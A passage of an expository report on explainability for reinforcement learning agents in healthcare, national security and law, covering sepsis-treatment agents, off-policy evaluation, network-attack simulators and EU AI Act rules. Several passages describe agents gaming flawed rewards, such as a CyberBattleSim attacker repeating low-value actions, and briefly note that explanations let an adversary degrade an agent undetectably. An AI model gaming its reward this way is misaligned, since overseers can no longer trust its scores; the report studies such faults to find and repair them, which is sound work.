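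One of the planned faults is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. If a large treasure is three steps away and a small one is one step away, an agent with the correct discount factor values them at about 9.7 and 0.99. The faulty agent values them at 0.27 and 0.3, so it takes the small one.

A video would show the agent going to the small treasure, but two other faults on the list could cause the same behaviour. In one, the training program caps all large rewards at the same value, so the agent cannot tell the treasures apart. In the other, the large treasure is worth only 1.5 points. A video that makes the agent's goal obvious may therefore do little to help a developer repair the agent. The developer could learn more by placing both treasures one step away. The agent with the wrong discount factor would take the large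 one, while the agent with capped rewards would have no preference.

The proposal by Rachum and colleagues, published in August 2026, presents a design and three hypotheses but no results. One hypothesis is that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. Their next step is a pilot study.

Some evidence already suggests that explanations can help people find faults. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 study of a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. Non-experts looked at altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently, and the share who identified the fault rose from 57 to 90 per cent. That study tested one kind of explanation, whereas EvalXRL would compare several on the same faults.

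Using a language model makes such comparisons much cheaper, but a page of numbers may help the model where a person would prefer a picture. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking the model's results against the judgements of about 12 people with programming experience. The model may also recognise common bugs from its training data. The invented faults may differ from those in working systems.

A good repair score would not show that an explanation produces calibrated trust. A developer can run an agent repeatedly, change its training and test the result, while a driver may have only a second or two to decide whether to brake.

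## What healthcare requires

A medical agent cannot experiment on patients the way a game-playing agent can lose thousands of games while it learns, so researchers usually train it on the records of patients whom doctors have already treated. This method is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Researchers can test a Pong agent by letting it play, but they have to estimate a medical agent's return from what happened when doctors made different decisions, because no doctor has followed the agent's policy.

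*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare published since 2016. Only three tested an agent in a trial with new human patients, and one of those agents was for insulin dosing. Two studies used simulated patients, and the other 45 used only past records.

### Estimating a return from past records

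A common way to make the estimate is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the agent would have. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* describes it as one of the most widely used approaches. For each decision, researchers divide the probability that the agent would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would. Multiplying these ratios over all of a patient's decisions gives the patient's weight, *w*. If *G* is the patient's return, then

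estimated return = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose researchers have records of 100 patients, and for each patient a doctor made one decision about whether to give a certain drug. Doctors never give it to mildly ill patients and withhold it from critically ill patients only 1 per cent of the time. The researchers want to evaluate an agent that never gives the drug.

| | Patients | Survived | Weight of each |
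|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, no drug | 80 | 76 | 1 |
| Critically ill, drug | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Of the doctors' patients, 86 per cent survived. The agent's estimated survival rate is 76/80, or 95 per cent, although it would leave every critically ill patient untreated. If doctors had withheld the drug from one of the 20 critically ill patients and that patient had died, the estimate would fall to 76/180, or 42 per cent. That patient's weight would be 1/0.01 = 100, more than the combined weight of the 80 mildly ill patients.

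*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* raises this problem for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An agent that always withheld treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high estimate, because doctors rarely withhold it. The method also depends on how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate. If doctors really withheld the drug 2 per cent of the time, the one untreated patient would have a weight of 50, and the estimate would be 58 per cent instead of 42.

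The problem is worse for longer treatments. If doctors have a 50% chance of agreeing with the agent at each of ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 gets the treatment the agent would have chosen throughout. An evaluation with 10,000 patients would then depend on about ten of them.

A readable policy would help in the example above, since any doctor who read "never give the drug" would reject it, however high its estimated return. But many errors in medical agents are harder to recognise.

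### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an agent that learned from intensive-care records how much of each to give. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* recounts that the agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to the agent's recommendations, and outcomes worsened as the gap grew.

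That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent recommends the same moderate dose to everybody. If doctors give very high doses mainly to patients who are close to death, the patients whose doses differ most from the recommendation will die most often, even if the recommendation is worthless. A fair comparison needs equally ill patients, but records leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling* also cites researchers who argue that every method of evaluating sepsis policies from records is unreliable, and that even the best may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

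Komorowski and colleagues explained the recommended doses by ranking the patient measurements by importance, and they found the ranking clinically sensible. However, blood pressure, which should rank high for a good vasopressor policy, would probably rank high for a bad one too. The ranking doesn't show whether low pressure raises or lowers the recommended dose, much as the importance maps for Pong didn't show what the agent used the opponent's paddle for.

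### Records that confuse cause and effect

Sepsis researchers commonly divide a hospital stay into four-hour blocks and average the measurements in each. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 9:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:15, and the pressure recovers by 10:00. The average for the block from 8:00 to 12:00 is close to normal. If the agent learns from the average and the treatment in the same block, the doctor will appear to have given a vasopressor to a patient with nearly normal pressure.

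Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that most papers from the past decade on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own, misaligned the times in their data, so agents sometimes used later events to predict earlier ones. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), the resulting agents would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In simulations, these agents left mortality unchanged, while agents trained without the flaw reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. If the test records are misaligned in the same way, the problem does not show in the estimated return.

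The recommended remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous block. Frost and colleagues point out that this can cause the opposite error. The drop in pressure at 9:00 now falls after the decision, so it looks like an effect of the drug that corrected it. Among intensive-care patients receiving insulin, they found that dividing the records into blocks reversed the apparent order of more than 70 per cent of the pairs of glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same block.

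They then trained agents to give insulin to 30 simulated patients with diabetes. All the agents trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. For agents trained on records in blocks, an evaluation on the same records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. This evaluation used a model trained to predict returns rather than using importance sampling, so changing the estimation method does not necessarily solve the problem. Agents trained on the original, irregular times beat the clinician, and their estimates were reasonably accurate. Dividing records into blocks may do less damage in real hospitals, because doctors act when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulated decisions came at random times.

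Researchers found these faults by examining how they had prepared the data and by running agents in simulators, not by explaining a policy. A decision tree trained on the same records would have learned the same mistakes, but a doctor reading it might have questioned a rule such as "if blood pressure is normal, start a vasopressor". A ranking of features would not have contained that rule.

### When to start vasopressin

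In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors usually try to raise it with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials provide little evidence on when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The agent learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in shock.

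The table compares its recommendations with what doctors did for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The times and doses are medians.

| | Doctors | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours from onset of shock to start | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The agent's return, as estimated by importance sampling, was higher than the doctors'. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' decisions matched the agent's.

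To explain the policy, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the measurements at the times when the agent recommended vasopressin. These values explain the agent's behaviour, not the outcome. If doctors had withheld vasopressin from some patients they considered beyond help, those patients would have died more often and the agent's advice would have looked better than it was, but the Shapley values would have been the same. The researchers needed other checks for such hidden differences. In one, they tested whether following the advice was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. No treatment should affect that, so an association would have pointed to a fault in the analysis.

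The table's simple summary was more useful to critics than the Shapley values because they could compare "start earlier and more often" with existing trials. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, made this comparison and urged caution. In pooled trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (plausible range 0.87 to 1.04), so the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. The guide added that some earlier studies suggested timing matters. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Even so, the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* counted OVISS among the emerging evidence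 for starting earlier.

VASSPR, a large randomised trial with results reported in October 2026, did not show that starting vasopressin earlier in septic shock reduces deaths. Its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that alternated between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other once it reached 0.4. Among the 3,959 patients, 31.8 per cent died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0 per cent under the late one (HealthDay, *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality*, 2026).

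VASSPR is a reasonable test of the general advice to start vasopressin earlier. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 under the early strategy and 0.34 under the late one, a gap similar to the one between the OVISS agent and doctors. But VASSPR did not test the agent, which uses many measurements to choose who receives vasopressin and when. The strategies also overlapped. Even among the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ, 68.0 per cent received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7 per cent under the late one, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Testing whether the agent picks the right moment for each patient would require a trial of the agent itself.

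### Justifying a treatment by past patients

A doctor may find it easier to question a recommendation if it comes with the cases behind it. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the Accountable Offline Controller to base every decision on a small set of past cases. Unlike a PW-Net, which always uses the same prototypes, it selects new cases each time:

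1. An encoder turns the patient's present measurements, history and a possible treatment into a list of numbers.
2. The program finds a few past cases whose lists surround this one, and calculates the weights with which their average comes closest to it.
3. It averages the outcomes of those cases with the same weights to predict the outcome of the treatment.
4. It repeats this for other treatments, discards those that past cases match poorly, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

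Suppose three past cases support giving a patient oxygen, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outcomes of 8, 6 and 10. The predicted outcome is the weighted average, 4 + 1.8 + 2 = 7.8. If the cases for withholding oxygen give a predicted outcome of 5.2, the controller recommends oxygen, and a doctor can look up the three patients.

Discarding poorly matched treatments guards against policies like the one that never gives the drug, because no past cases of untreated critical patients support it. In a simulated pendulum task where higher scores are better, the controller scored −1.25 when it considered only the better-matched half of the possible actions and −853 when it considered them all. The best black-box method scored −1.34 with the same amount of data. However, the program keeps a fixed share of the options, so it can still recommend a treatment when none of them matches past cases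 well.

The test on real patients was more limited. Sun and colleagues used records of more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California and considered only one decision, whether to use an oxygen device. They tested a variant that imitates doctors and does not use outcomes. It matched the doctors' decisions about as often as a black-box network did. The controller can therefore cite precedents without losing accuracy as an imitator, but the test did not measure whether patients would do better if doctors followed it. This variant can also cite only that doctors made the same choice before, whereas the full method would cite the results.

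In difficult cases, the precedents tended to be mixed, which is a useful warning to a doctor. But the encoder still determines which patients count as similar, so the objection to prototypes applies here too. And if the doctors in the records gave a treatment mainly to healthier patients, its good outcomes will make it look better than it is.

### How doctors respond to explained advice

Experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect that explanations alone will help doctors catch bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI's suggested doses clearly influenced their prescriptions, but adding an explanation that showed the most important features did not increase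 that influence. What doctors said about the explanations' usefulness was also unrelated to how much the explanations affected their choices.

This shows how much the advice influenced doctors, but not whether they followed it when they should have. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that more directly, with a diagnostic model instead of a reinforcement learning agent. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, with help from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that influenced the model. Without a model, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

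| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

These explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. An explanation that produced calibrated trust would have removed most of the harm.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that we should expect this. They accept that explanations can help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but deny that current methods can reassure a doctor about the model's output for an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, and a doctor will tend to assume it found what a doctor would have looked for. Like London, they would rely on thorough validation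 instead.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* replies that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of a tool. The sepsis cases partly support this, because validation on past records failed in them. But they don't support the explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise, since neither the AI Clinician's feature ranking nor the Shapley values in OVISS could have shown that an estimate was too high. A policy that doctors can read in full answers the objection better, because doctors then don't have to guess what the model found. They would still need a trial to know whether the policy saves lives.

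### What regulators ask for

In the United States, binding law makes explanation a condition for avoiding regulation as a medical device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous glucose reading.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
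3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It enables them to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition is not illegal, but it remains a device under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's advisory interpretation of these conditions. To meet the fourth, it recommends that developers list the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unusual data for the individual patient. Developers may use other means if professionals can still review the basis for the software's recommendations. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition partly because doctors cannot find out which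 variables most influenced its recommendation.

An agent for treating sepsis would probably count as a device, however well it explained its recommendations. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also warns that time pressure increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. An agent that recommended starting vasopressin within the hour would also be unlikely to give professionals time to review its reasons.

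The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which are also advisory. The agencies call it valuable to explain how a device reaches its output when that information is "available and easily understood", which allows for black-box agents. They also recommend disclosing known biases, gaps in the data and the results of clinical studies. Doctors would have learned more about the sepsis agents from a plain statement that nobody had tested the policy on new patients than from a ranking of features.

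The rules for AI devices are still developing. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage the devices afterwards. Meanwhile, the agency has withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

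## What national security requires

An agent that defends a computer network faces attackers who look for its mistakes and then try to cause them. A hospital's patients may change over time, but not in order to defeat the agent that helps treat them.

### Prototypes and systems in service

Researchers are testing reinforcement learning agents that defend computer networks, control high-speed vehicles and look for security gaps at nuclear plants. The studies below tested prototypes in simulators or on test networks, and none reports an agent in service. The US military does use other AI in operations. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

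The nuclear work comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear security agency. *Reinforcement Learning for Improved PPS* (Shoman, 2026) describes agents that play an intruder and learn the most vulnerable route into a simulated plant. Other agents learned to design the defences, but the project's stakeholders thought it more important to discover how an intruder might behave. The intruder can now break through barriers, leave debris that slows movement or blocks the view, and plan with only partial knowledge of the site.

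A plant's designers can tell from an intruder agent's high score that their defences are weak, but not what to change. Security engineers often look for the critical detection point, the last place on a route where detecting the intruder still leaves guards enough time to respond. Shoman reports that this measure does not fit the learned intruders well, so the project is developing interpretable ones. The agents also cannot yet assess a plant they have not trained on.

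### Few real attacks, and opponents who adapt

Real events in national security are rare, so there is little to test an agent on. Suppose a network-defence agent has stopped all 20 of the serious attacks it has met. An agent that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of that record. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones. An agent may fail in only 1 per cent of situations, but an opponent who can find and recreate one of them may make it fail every time.

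PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) describes the shortage of data in nuclear monitoring, where analysts search thousands of signals for the few that might come from nuclear activity. PNNL scientists illustrate the risk this poses with a program that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. These examples concern classifiers, but an agent trained on a few recorded attacks could learn a similar shortcut.

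Simulators can supply far more attacks, but a high reward in a simulator can mislead. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, studied agents that attack networks of up to 500 machines in Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim. They warn that an agent can raise its reward by repeating low-value actions that do not advance the attack. They track the agent's value estimates and errors during training to catch such problems early, but they have not tested whether security professionals find these signals useful.

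### Finding the limits of a flight controller

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues combined tests with explanations to evaluate an agent controlling a simulated passenger vehicle during an emergency descent. Once a second, the agent chose the angle at which the vehicle met the air. The vehicle had to descend from 30 km to 3 km, starting at 3 km per second. The agent took 35.5 seconds, compared with 27.1 seconds for the best solution that a conventional method found.

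When the researchers then varied the starting conditions, the agent still completed every mission with variations of up to about 20 per cent in speed, but only about 5 per cent in altitude. Altitude also had the largest overall effect on the agent's choices, as measured by Shapley values. Raz and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the agent is so sensitive to altitude.

Another of their tests casts some doubt on that explanation. When they falsified the altitude reading during the first 20 seconds without changing the vehicle's true altitude, the agent still reached its target unless the error was very large. Starting higher also changes the flight, so the failures may come from a harder descent and not from how the agent uses its altimeter. The Shapley values cannot separate these two causes. The tests are more useful because engineers can use them to determine how accurate the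 sensors must be and when to let another system take over.

### Finding the decisive steps of an attack

Most attribution methods explain one action at a time, but a security analyst may want to know which step made a whole attack succeed or fail. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, rank the steps of an episode by their importance to the final reward. They train a separate model on recorded episodes to make the prediction

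final reward = θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + … + b

For each step, one network computes a weight θ and another computes a value g, both taking earlier steps into account. The constant b is the same for every episode. AIRS discards steps whose states have little correlation with the reward and ranks the rest by the size of θ. This ranking can differ from one based on how much each step adds to the prediction. A step with θ = 3 and g = 0.1 adds 0.3 but ranks above a step with θ = 1 and g = 2, which adds 2.

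Yu and colleagues tested AIRS's rankings by replacing the agent's action at the top-ranked step, or in a short run of steps, with a random one. They then calculated the ratio of the resulting change in reward to the change from disturbing randomly chosen steps. AIRS had the highest ratio in all four applications: driving, altering malware to evade detection, dishonest cryptocurrency mining, and moving through a company's network. Its advantage was sometimes small. In one network, disturbing the step AIRS chose changed the reward by 1,539 points, compared with 1,491 for a step chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and 1,444 for a random step.

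The most useful result came from CyberBattleSim. In one episode, the attacker kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS marked a step in the middle of the episode as the most important, and when the researchers replaced the action there with a random one, the attacker went on to capture the whole network. They traced the repeated attacks to two faults in the reward: the simulator did not penalise the attacker for taking time, and it rewarded attacks between captured machines. Microsoft acknowledged both faults. The table shows how often newly trained attackers succeeded after each repair.

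| Reward | Machines in a chain | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| No pay for attacks between captured machines | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both repairs | 99.7% | 92.5% |

Yu and colleagues used AIRS to decide where to look, but they found the cause by examining the agent's actions and the reward. Someone who only counted attacks on captured machines might have found it too. They did not compare debugging with and without AIRS, and they left user tests for future work.

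The steps that AIRS selects as important are not always mistakes. For the cryptocurrency agent, the researchers took the five states that AIRS selected most often and made the agent choose a random alternative action in each. The reward rose in two states and fell in three. They kept the two helpful changes, which together raised the average reward by 0.301. In driving, further training on the steps AIRS selected raised the success rate from 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers did not test whether the same amount of training on other steps would have worked as well.

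### Building explanations into training

*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) uses explanations to train an agent that defends a company network against intruders. The intruders stay hidden and advance in stages, from scouting the network to stealing data. The agent can respond by isolating a machine, cancelling a user's credentials or blocking traffic, but a mistaken response disrupts ordinary work.

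The system draws a graph of how programs, files and network connections affect one another. One neural network encodes the graph and another estimates the stage of the attack. The system then produces three explanations: the part of the graph that supports the estimated stage, the moments that influenced the estimate, and the internal features that influenced the action. Training maximises

usual objective − 0.1 × mismatch + 0.05 × confidence

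The mismatch is the squared distance between the proportions in which features influence the action and the proportions that the graph and the estimated stage support. Suppose the action depends on two features in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3, while the evidence supports 0.4 and 0.6. The mismatch is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the penalty is 0.018. Confidence is a score for how complete, concentrated and consistent the explanations are.

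Phan and Bauschert compared DeepXplain with their earlier agent, DeepStage, on a test network under scripted attacks. The second column of the table shows DeepStage with explanations added after training.

| | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Explanation fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph in the explanation | 0.46 | 0.31 |

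The improvement in confidence is weak evidence, because DeepXplain's training rewarded that score directly. One part of the score, with a weight of 0.4, measures the share of the graph's total importance that the explanation covers. The program keeps enough of the graph to cover at least 90 per cent, so this part adds at least 0.36 whatever the agent does. Fidelity is a better test because it measures how far the model's certainty drops when the researchers remove the evidence that the explanation marks as important.

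The graph explanation also concerns the predicted stage of the attack, not the agent's action. An analyst who asks why the agent isolated a server would see evidence that an attack had reached a certain stage. To learn why the agent chose isolation instead of blocking traffic, the analyst would have to examine the internal features that a neural network computes, which may not have plain meanings.

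The agent stopped more attacks, so explanation terms in training don't necessarily reduce performance. However, the results are averages of ten runs with no measure of spread, and the scripted attackers did not learn from the agent's responses. Nobody tested whether analysts made better decisions with the explanations.

### Looking for weaknesses before deployment

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has built a toolkit called ARLIN to find an agent's weak points before deployment. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. ARLIN runs a trained agent, records its states, actions and value estimates, and sorts similar moments into clusters. It then compares how sure the agent was of its actions, what return it expected and what reward it received. A map of the moves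 between clusters shows which actions lead to failure.

In the game LunarLander, one cluster contained crashes that the agent's estimates had predicted, so both the expected return and the reward were low. In another, the craft drifted off the screen when the estimates indicated success, so the expected return was high but the reward was low. The second kind of failure is more dangerous for a supervisor who relies on those estimates for warning. Knowing where it happens could help the supervisor judge how much to trust the agent.

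The evidence comes only from this game, and Tapley and colleagues did not show that repairing the agent would make it fail less often. ARLIN finds weaknesses only in states that the agent visits during recording. An opponent would try to force the agent into other states, so testers would need to record it under hostile conditions too.

### Testing, keeping records and explaining

Military rules on AI contain three duties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network-defence agent wrongly isolates a server that a command centre needs.

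| Duty | What it would provide after the mistake |
|---|---|
| Testing | How often the agent made such mistakes in trials |
| Keeping records | Which version acted, on what input, and what data trained it |
| Explaining | Which part of the input led it to isolate the server |

With complete records, investigators may be able to replay an agent's decision exactly and still not know why the agent made it. Even if they can correctly explain a mistake, they cannot tell from the explanation how often it will happen again.

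The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Most clearly, it requires developers to verify the hardware and software and show in realistic trials that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require an explanation for every action or set a standard for how faithful an explanation must be.

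These requirements may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

In 2020 the US defence department adopted the principle that AI should be *traceable*. The principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people develop and operate it, and calls for methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. This is mainly a duty to keep records, with a general duty to understand the system.

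The principle of *explainability and traceability* in NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, mostly through review procedures, verification and validation. It leaves members to decide how much understanding is appropriate and does not name any method of explanation.

A newer Pentagon instruction is much more precise about record-keeping. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must also review AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security. The instruction governs how teams write software, so it would not oblige anyone to explain what an agent does in use.

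### Speed and secrecy

One objection to explanations is that they take too much time in a fast operation. According to the US targeting doctrine that officials revised in April 2026, described in the Bloomberg report, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Computing an explanation can be quick, and once trained, AIRS explained 500 malware episodes in about 25 seconds, or 0.05 seconds each. But a person needs far longer to read and judge an explanation, and the attack may be over by then.

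This is a good argument against making an operator approve every explanation during an attack, but developers can do most of the checking earlier. They can use explanations to find faults during training, as Yu and colleagues did, and test the agent to decide where it may act alone. Investigators can study its decisions afterwards. The flight controller, for example, would not need to produce explanations in the air if engineers had already set the altitudes at which it must hand over control.

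A more serious objection is that an explanation can show an opponent how to defeat the agent. In *Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance*, Tapley and Weissman (2024) used ARLIN's results to reduce an agent's performance while making the interference hard to detect. AIRS could also help criminals, since the changes that improved the cryptocurrency agent would make a real dishonest miner more profitable.

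Developers can restrict who sees the explanations, but secrecy does not remove the weaknesses they reveal. An opponent may still find them by probing the agent or by training an attacking agent against a copy. Defenders are therefore usually better off looking first, provided that they repair what they find or limit the agent's use. If they do neither, anyone who steals their analysis will know where to attack.

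## What law requires

When an automated decision harms someone, that person may need to know the reasons to decide whether to challenge it. The official who supervises the system may need them to notice when it goes wrong, and a court may need them to judge whether the decision was lawful. European and American law recognise a duty to each of them, and an explanation that suits one may be useless to the others.

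Legislators and judges developed these rules for automated decisions in general, not for reinforcement learning. The leading cases concern scores that rate a person once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, includes a category for "AI systems that learn from their environment", but uses it only to describe which systems an outside assessor is competent to check.

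### Telling the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but requires safeguards in each case. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

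The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good.

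An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK needed much more: the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company must still explain a complex system. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

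The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand but did not account for the refusal, and the Court held that the agency would have to explain any such discrepancy. A post-hoc explanation that only sounds reasonable would fail for the same reason.

However, the Court did not require an inherently interpretable model. A company can change one entry in a person's record, rerun a black-box model and see whether the result changes. This correctly shows whether that change alone affects the result, but it may miss changes that matter only in combination.

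Article 22 does not obviously cover cases where a person makes the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract.

The AI Act goes further. In the European Commission's current text, Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

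### Helping a person oversee the system

An overseer deals with many cases and needs to know where the system tends to fail. The one-line explanation that might satisfy CK ("with a longer payment history, you would have passed") would not show that. Two articles of the AI Act address this need. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override the output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, which the FDA also warns about in its guidance.

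Neither article prescribes a kind of explanation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and overseers must be able to interpret the output in light of the tools available. A developer could therefore argue that a well-tested black box with clear instructions complies.

These two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them. The table shows the dates as of late 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists.

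| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on the most natural reading |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

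The date when Article 86's right to an explanation takes effect is open to dispute. The article covers only high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the section that defines those systems but not the chapter that contains the article. An organisation could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

As the last row shows, an older system is exempt from most of the new rules until 2030 unless its design changes significantly. If an agent keeps adjusting its policy after the deadline, it is unclear whether that counts as such a change.

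Developers also lack most of the technical standards they need. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

### Giving a court reasons it can review

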